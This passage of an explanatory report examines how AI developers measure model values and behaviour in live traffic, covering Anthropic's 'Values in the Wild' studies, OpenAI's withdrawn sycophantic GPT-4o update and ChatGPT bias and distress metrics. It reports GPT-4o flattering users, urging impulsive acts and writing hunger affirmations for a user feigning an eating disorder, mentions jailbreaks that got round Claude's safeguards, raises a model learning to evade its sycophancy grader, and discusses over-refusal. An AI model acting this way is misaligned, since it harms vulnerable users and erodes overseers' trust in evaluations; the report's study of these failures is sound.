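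A few rare values were the opposite of what Anthropic intended, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Most of these appeared in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, or some 30 in the sample. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a post accompanying the paper, says the most likely cause is jailbreaks, which users employ to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers passed possible cases to the company's safety teams. This is the study's clearest practical success, since a fixed list of test questions might never have included those jailbreaks. But some of the labels may be wrong. Reviewers noticed that the grader could confuse Claude's values with those in a text Claude had been asked to write, such as "religious devotion" in a prayer. A speech for a fictional tyrant could be labelled "dominance" in the same way.

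### Where 98.8 and 94 per cent come from

"Values in the Wild" reports that human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8 per cent of the time. They checked 80 conversations, so the figure reflects a single failure. The reported margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, which puts the upper limit above 100 per cent and shows how little such a small sample can establish.

Nobody could read the main sample, so six reviewers divided up conversations that users had submitted as feedback. These users may not be typical. The reviewers thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the grader's list covered them and whether its reasoning was sound. Seeing the grader's answer may have made them more likely to accept it than if they had labelled the conversations independently. The researchers also did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another, which they list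 as a limitation.

The 94 per cent figure refers to the filter for subjective conversations, which the reviewers checked on 90 conversations. The main text gives it as the filter's accuracy in separating subjective conversations from objective ones, which understates how well the filter did the task that mattered. According to the appendix, it separated them correctly in 97.8 per cent of cases and chose the exact level out of four in 94.4 per cent.

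Agreement was lowest, at 90 per cent, for the label describing how Claude responded to the user's values. The 3.0 per cent figure for strong resistance comes from that label, and a grader that is wrong one time in ten can greatly distort the count of such a rare response.

### Eight weeks, and a new model

The sampling ended on 25 February, and Anthropic published the paper on 21 April, according to VIVE's *Anthropic Probed Claude's Mind* (2025), a post on a headset maker's blog. The 55-day delay was short compared with most academic research. Part of it went on further sampling, until 6 March, and on reviewing every group of values by hand.

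Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91 per cent of the conversations sampled for "Values in the Wild", but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February, while sampling was still under way. By the day the paper was published, the newer model had been available for eight weeks.

Huang and colleagues anticipated the problem and collected another 700,000 conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 27 February and 6 March. They describe the results as very similar. Eight of the ten most common values were the same, and helpfulness fell from 24.0 to 22.3 per cent. But strong resistance fell from 3.0 to 2.1 per cent, a drop of almost a third, which is far too large to be chance in samples of 300,000. They also compared the models and the older Claude 3 Opus on two matched tasks. The table shows the percentage of conversations with strong resistance.

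| Conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Creative writing | 9.4* | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Software development | 0.7* | 0.3 | 0.0 |

*From the original mixed sample, which was 91 per cent Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In creative writing, the newer Sonnet model resisted slightly more often than the sample dominated by its predecessor, although its overall rate was lower. Claude 3 Opus had by far the highest overall rate but the lowest rate in both matched tasks. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask each model to do. An auditor who compared only overall rates could easily attribute a difference to a model update when it came from a change in users' requests.

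### The study as an audit

Like a production audit, the study uses conversations from the deployed system and ends in a public report, but it lacks a criterion because nobody has decided what rate of strong resistance would be acceptable. A single threshold would make little sense, since a very low rate could mean that Claude helps with harmful requests or that few people make them, and a high rate could mean that it refuses reasonable ones.

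"Values in the Wild" lacks independence because Anthropic chose the questions, ran the analysis and used its own models as graders. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's training emphasised helpfulness, which may predispose it to find that value. They add that a Claude model may be better at recognising the principles behind Claude's answers, and that using one helps protect privacy. Both points are reasonable, but protecting privacy does not rule out an outside check. Graders from several companies could label the same public conversations, and large disagreements would show which values depend on the choice of grader.

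Outsiders could not repeat the measurement on Claude's own traffic because only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools, as Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted. The method also needs a large number of real conversations, so it can't be used before release. A company can use it to find a problem in a model that is already public, but needs another way to decide whether to release that model.

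Anthropic published the taxonomy, the frequency of each value and the full prompts, which makes much of the work reusable. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses a prompt that closely matches Anthropic's, so others appear to have adopted the method. Any company with its own logs could do the same. But repeated measurement would need a fixed list of values, because the grader generates its own labels. One version of the grader might write "transparency" where the next writes "openness", which would change the measured frequencies even if the answers had stayed the same.

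### The measurements that followed

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applied similar methods to a more specific harm, looking for patterns of disempowerment such as conversations that risk leaving a user with a distorted view of reality. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025 and published the results in January, within about six weeks. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality was rarer, at about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Software development made up around 40 per cent of use but carried little risk, so an average over all traffic would hide where the risk is concentrated.

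These results are closer to what an auditor could use because they concern defined harms. But a rating of disempowerment "potential" is a judgement about the conversation and does not establish that the user came to believe something false. The researchers found signs of actual disempowerment at lower rates.

Anthropic returned to values in general with *Claude's values across models and languages*, published on 13 July 2026. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into a fixed list of 339, and the grader marked each as present or absent in 309,815 subjective conversations. They then looked at which values tend to occur together and reduced the list to four scales on which each conversation has a position: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. The sample drew equally on three models and 20 languages, and the analysis adjusted for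 task, topic and the user's values, which addresses the problem with overall totals in the earlier study.

Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14. These differences are small. If positions on the scale follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic says it does not yet know how much of the variation between languages is desirable, so this study too lacks a standard for judging its results.

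The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that the four scales capture only about 15 per cent of the variation left after those adjustments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. Anthropic also notes that the profiles match what users and its own staff say about the models. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check because the profiles largely match descriptions Anthropic had already given.

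The traffic came from two weeks in May, so the delay was between six and nine weeks, about the same as in 2025. Comparing the two studies' percentages can't show whether Claude has become more cautious, because their methods differed. In the first, the grader created its own labels for a representative sample, while the second used a fixed list and gave every language equal weight.

In the same post, Anthropic says that running these profiles before and after each release "could flag unexpected shifts", but doesn't say that it already does this. The fixed list would make such comparisons easier, though profiling a model before release would still require a supply of realistic conversations. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the team's findings lead to new evaluations and changes in Claude's behaviour, but gives no schedule for repeating the measurements.

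No other company appears to have published a comparable inventory of the values its models express in real conversations. The nearest comparison across companies is a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which tested models from several developers on invented scenarios that force a choice between values. Claude models put more weight on "ethical responsibility" than the others did.

### Outside researchers, without the conversations

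In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use Claude's traffic to study their own questions for the first time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations, processed with Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights). None of the three set out to measure values. Oxford came closest, and its early results linked Claude's behaviour to users' feelings. For example, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

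Anthropic ran the analyses for the researchers, who never saw a conversation. The agreements limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff withheld or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, mostly because those groups described ways around the safeguards. Staff also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected poor wording had produced misleading groups.

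Wording the questions was a persistent difficulty. Anthropic's researchers refine a question many times over several weeks, but a privacy review of every attempt would have made that impractical for outsiders, so they had to practise on WildChat, where people could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. The partnerships began in February, the conversations dated from April and May, and the first results appeared in August. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive.

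The appendix also warns against using the groups to measure prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the model that names them tends to exaggerate problems. For example, it may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-answer questions instead. By that standard, the 2025 figure for strong resistance comes from a better type of question than the shares of individual values do, though reviewers agreed with its labels less often.

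Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare behaviour. It has invited other researchers to express interest in such studies, but has not yet decided whether it can run them on a larger scale.

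## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests passed, behaviour failed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong. The second describes each check in enough detail to see where a test of the model's values could have fitted in and why there was none.

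The fault was sycophancy, which here meant more than siding with a user against the facts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such answers need not contain a false statement, so they are harder to test for than a wrong date.

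### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest remedy available, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

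OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem in production, whereas Anthropic published its results eight weeks after sampling Claude's traffic. But OpenAI's speed depended on the fault being obvious. The company says its staff were watching user feedback, among other signals, but does not mention any measurement of sycophancy. A smaller increase in sycophancy might have drawn few complaints.

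The rollback did not fully remove the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored March version also had sycophancy issues. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique of OpenAI's two accounts, cites earlier cases of ChatGPT reinforcing users' delusions and argues that the April update made an existing pattern much worse.

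### Training on approval

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

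The company's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Researchers had already published evidence that user approval could have this effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people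 preferred. People also favoured truthful answers, but a company that gave more weight to user approval still had reason to check for sycophancy.

### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI's review before release had four main parts. The table shows what each part covered and what the company has said about the result.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
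| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations were the formal barrier, since a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track general progress than to stop a release. No test in the deployment process specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the deployment process.

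An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These tests can be very precise. If users chose the new version in 53 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 52 to 54 per cent. The company could then be almost certain that users preferred the new version, but it wouldn't know whether they preferred it because it gave better advice or because it praised them more.

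The ratings were also weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in deciding whether the training had worked. The model was likely to score well even if it had learned to please people instead of helping them. A short test also provides little evidence about the effects of months of flattery. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

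Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes a more specific warning. Four employees said users had preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

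The two versions are partly compatible, because staff could have discussed sycophancy in a chat channel without recording it as a finding of the formal test. OpenAI also says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the employees' account is right, the testers had identified the fault more precisely than the phrase "slightly off" suggests.

OpenAI says it had to weigh good evaluation and A/B test results against some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". According to The Decoder's harsher summary of the investigation, management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but in both accounts the company released the update after favourable A/B tests, despite testers' unease.

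The offline tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the A/B tests could reward it, so their agreement was almost no evidence about the fault the testers had sensed. The results probably seemed stronger because several of them agreed. OpenAI could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to look for a missing measurement, and held the release until someone had made it.

### The tests researchers already had

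One such measurement, SycophancyEval, had been public for 18 months. Sharma and colleagues published the tests, with code and data, in October 2023 and ran them on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They built on 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, who had a simulated user state a view and checked whether the model's answer shifted towards it.

SycophancyEval contains four tests. In the first, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, once without any hint and once after the user says, for instance, that they like it or wrote it. GPT-4 then judges whether the second set of comments is more positive. In the second, the user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the researchers record whether the model abandons a correct answer. An early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.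 The third test adds a tentative opinion to a factual question. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27 per cent and affected GPT-4 least. In the fourth, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. This test has only 300 prompts, and simple text matching can score the answers.

OpenAI could have run these tests cheaply on the old and new versions of GPT-4o. A large increase in sycophancy would have justified a closer look even without an agreed limit. Such a limit would be hard to set. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models and intermediate training versions. Every one trained beyond the initial stage sometimes dropped a stated answer when the user objected, so a rule that allowed no sycophancy would have blocked them all.

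It is less certain that SycophancyEval would have caught this fault. Three of its four tests involve a factual answer, while much of what OpenAI described in April was emotional validation. The feedback test comes closest, but praising a poem is different from encouraging someone to act on impulse. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and finds that the research does not evaluate whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. OpenAI's two accounts give no score for the withdrawn version on any such test.

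### What OpenAI changed

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* complained that the account suggested the company had learned little. The second account supplied much of the missing detail, and Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

In that account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised an optional early testing phase for some releases and public notes on even subtle updates. Outsiders can check some of this in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models.

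The first good evidence came about three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested the new models for sycophancy both before release and on live users. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64 per cent. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

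The live measurement corrected a basic weakness of the April tests, because OpenAI now used an A/B test to measure sycophancy as well as what users liked. The two methods gave similar results, which suggests that the fixed test was a reasonable guide to the change in live traffic. For live traffic, though, OpenAI reported only the relative drop, so a reader can't tell whether sycophancy fell from, say, 10 per cent of responses to 3 or from 1 per cent to 0.3.

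OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same kind of grader produced the later test results, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but argues that training against the visible behaviour could eventually make sycophancy harder to notice. The falls of 69 and 75 per cent can't rule this out unless the grader also detects subtler sycophancy.

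OpenAI later added related harms to its published safety tests. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations for emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in April, and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's published record on sycophancy is weaker in 2026. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), for a chat model released in March, includes simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. The safety, health and hallucination sections of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, don't include one either. The same sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also lack one, as do its main alignment tests. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests without publishing the results. Outsiders can verify that it tested GPT-5 for sycophancy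 both before release and in live traffic, but not that it has made either kind of test a routine condition of release.

There is some evidence that behaviour tests can now block a model's deployment. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. However, it introduced them mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, and the alignment tests described in the model's card cover behaviours such as evading restrictions and misreporting work, not flattery.

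The release of GPT-5.3 Instant shows that a test can also be part of the release process without deciding the outcome. The model did worse than its predecessor in offline tests on self-harm, but OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It released the model and promised to investigate why the results differed. The online evidence was better than in April 2025 because staff had reviewed the answers for safety instead of relying on their popularity. Still, OpenAI again had to choose between conflicting evidence, and the system card gives no rule for doing so.

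### How far one case goes

The main obstacle in April 2025 was organisational rather than technical. Researchers had published a sycophancy test that cost little to run, OpenAI's specification discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk. Within about three months of the rollback, the company had an offline test and a way to measure sycophancy in live traffic. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, some AI experts were shocked that OpenAI had not fully tested ChatGPT for sycophancy by April 2025.

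This case doesn't show that organisation is the main obstacle for every value. Sycophancy is relatively easy to test because a researcher can change the user's stated opinion and hold everything else constant. There is no equally simple test of whether a model is too cautious or too frank. The case is also known because the failure was conspicuous enough for users to report. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and one public failure can't show how many smaller shifts went unnoticed, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

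A sycophancy score might not have changed the decision either. Experienced staff warned OpenAI about the update, and it released the update anyway. It might also have disregarded a higher score on a new test with no agreed limit, given the favourable A/B result.

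## ChatGPT's live traffic: measuring political slant and signs of distress

In October 2025, six months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published two studies of ChatGPT, one on political bias and one on users who may be in distress. Both measured ChatGPT's behaviour in production traffic as well as on test questions. In both studies, the cases being counted are so rare that a grader's mistakes can outnumber them, and OpenAI left out details that readers need to interpret its figures.

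### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five kinds of behaviour. The model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's political language, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several are legitimate, or refuse a political question without good reason. A grader can look for each of these in an ordinary answer, so the evaluation doesn't need the forced choices of the Political Compass Test.

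The test set has about 500 questions on 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The neutral question about the border, for instance, asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used.

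The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to check the grader against, and even these score above 0. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones.

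OpenAI then applied the method to a representative sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes and computer code, and OpenAI doesn't say what share was political. If one response in 100 was political, up to 1 per cent of the political ones could be biased, and if one in 1,000 was, up to 10 per cent could be.

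OpenAI doesn't give the sample size, the grader's error rate or the score at which a response counted as showing signs of bias. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 responses, even if the grader were perfect and found no bias in any of them. The cut-off matters because ideal answers score above zero, so someone had to decide how much bias to ignore. The study leaves out behaviour tied to web search, and its detailed results cover US English.

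### Signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress and how often the model's answers fall short of what OpenAI wants. It covers three areas, with a detailed guide to good and bad answers for each. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. The table compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 with the 3 October update.

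| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Fall in inadequate answers, live traffic | Adequate answers on hard test, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users who indicate a suicide plan or intent at roughly 1.2 million a week. In the table, the suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs.

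OpenAI's hard tests can correctly show that a model has improved but exaggerate how much users benefit. Each test contains more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail on them. On the test for psychosis and mania, inadequate answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a relative drop of 89 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94 per cent on the test and about 80 per cent in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61 per cent on the test and 65 per cent in traffic.

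OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card confirms the test scores for mental health and emotional reliance. For self-harm, it gives two other results, rises from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890, so the 77 and 91 per cent figures presumably come from a separate test.

As with its live measurement of sycophancy, OpenAI reported only relative falls in the rates for the model's answers, not the rates before and after. It also gave no sample sizes for traffic, no confidence intervals and no error rates for the systems that found the conversations. It warned that the prevalence estimates may "change materially" as its methods and users change.

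### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

Suppose one answer in 10,000 shows some bad behaviour, and a grader catches 90 per cent of these answers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million answers, the grader would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be right.

If the operator reports the share of flagged answers as the prevalence, it will report 1.01 per cent, about a hundred times the true rate. The general formula is:

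measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the grader's recall (the share of real cases it catches) and f is its false positive rate. When θ is tiny, false positives make up nearly all of the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the true prevalence is 0.1 per cent, even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all flags wrong.

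In a footnote, OpenAI compares detecting users in distress to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It doesn't say whether it corrected the published figures for those false positives. If it didn't, the figures could be too high.

The political figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses were flagged, so false flags can't have added more than that, and the main uncertainty is how many biased answers the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for customer-service-style transaction agents, reports an extreme case in which the grader flagged nothing in one data set. A result of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data. If OpenAI's grader caught only a fifth of the biased answers and raised no false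 flags, a measured rate of 0.01 per cent would mean a true rate of 0.05 per cent.

Grader errors can also distort the reported fall in bad answers between two versions of a model. If the old model gives 100 bad answers per million and the new one gives 20, the true fall is 80 per cent. If the grader also wrongly flags 100 good answers per million for each model, the measured rate falls from 200 to 120, or 40 per cent. If the new model's failures are harder for the grader to recognise, the measured fall is too large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore estimates the grader's errors separately for each side of a comparison, but finds that 48 labelled cases per side are too few for a precise result.

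### Correcting the count with human labels

The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, solves the formula for the true prevalence:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The operator has to estimate r and f by having people label some of the answers the grader has labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

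Ten points is useful when a grader passes 30 per cent of answers, as in that example, but useless for a behaviour that occurs in one answer out of 10,000. When a behaviour is that rare, small errors in f can ruin the correction. If the false positive rate estimated from human labels is 0.9 per cent instead of 1, the corrected prevalence is 0.12 per cent, twelve times the true figure. If the estimate is 1.1 per cent, the corrected prevalence is negative.

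Having people check the flagged answers is much more efficient. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,089 flagged answers and find nine real cases, the operator can estimate that the full set contains about 90. Dividing by the recall of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 cases in the million answers. Sampling error could still make this estimate wrong by a factor of two, which is far better than a factor of a hundred.

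Recall is harder to check. The ten missed cases are among 989,911 unflagged answers, and no practical random sample would find them. The operator has to estimate recall from a test set with many known cases and assume that it is the same in live traffic. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 trials per model typically produced no failures, and comparing two models directly took a few hundred thousand trials. The paper's method is meant to avoid running that many by making the failure artificially common and extrapolating back to its normal rate. Its estimates came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, but the method requires control over the model's internal outputs, so an outsider could not use it on ChatGPT.

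Companies can run such measurements routinely. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used daily for over a year to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. The system samples items with high risk scores more often, and a language model labels the sample. A separate model assigns the risk scores. To correct for this oversampling, the system gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen, so an item with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts for a fiftieth as much.

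Pinterest launches a measurement only if the model's labels are close enough to the majority vote of three people, and people keep checking random subsamples after launch. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when false positives become a substantial part of the total. When the figure jumps, experts review the most influential cases before accepting the change as real. Pinterest also keeps its absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders face a similar problem there.

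### How far graders and experts agree

These corrections treat the human label as correct, which is doubtful for contested judgements. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each approved answers at random would agree 50 per cent of the time if they approved half of them, and 68 per cent of the time if they approved 80 per cent.

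Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. OpenAI's range corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 in the first case and 0.09 to 0.28 in the second. OpenAI calls the reliability fair but gives no coefficient. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, a grader and human annotators agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

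Two studies of expert judgement reach very different results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight factors, using five-point scales. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and was worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

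Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement among clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with a reliability of 0.77. A language model following the same instructions reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. They had also trained together, received feedback between batches and worked for Spring Health, as do the test's developers.

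Specific questions probably explain much of the difference between the studies. But Bentley and colleagues' clinicians may agree partly because they learned one company's idea of a good answer, and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists might reject some of that company's rules. A detailed rubric makes an auditor's grading repeatable, but someone still has to justify the rules in it.

Even within one study, agreement depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which examined emotional support, two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing an answer was but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user. On endorsement, language models reached 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of the two experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes agreement easier, so the higher figures don't mean the models were better judges. For answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, *Using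 LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between people and finds that a single grader did slightly better than a panel.

Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of cases when they graded with the same instructions, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. This is weak evidence that the models are right, because two graders can agree by making the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that when the two models differed, GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

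*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.626 between the average score of three graders and the average score of three human raters across 100 answers. The graders generally agreed with the human raters but could differ substantially on a single answer. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found that people struggle to score individual cases of bias consistently, while a grader behaves much like the average rater. Graders are therefore better suited to comparing the average bias of two models than to OpenAI's production estimate, which depends on judging a few individual answers correctly.

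### Testing a detector without reading chats

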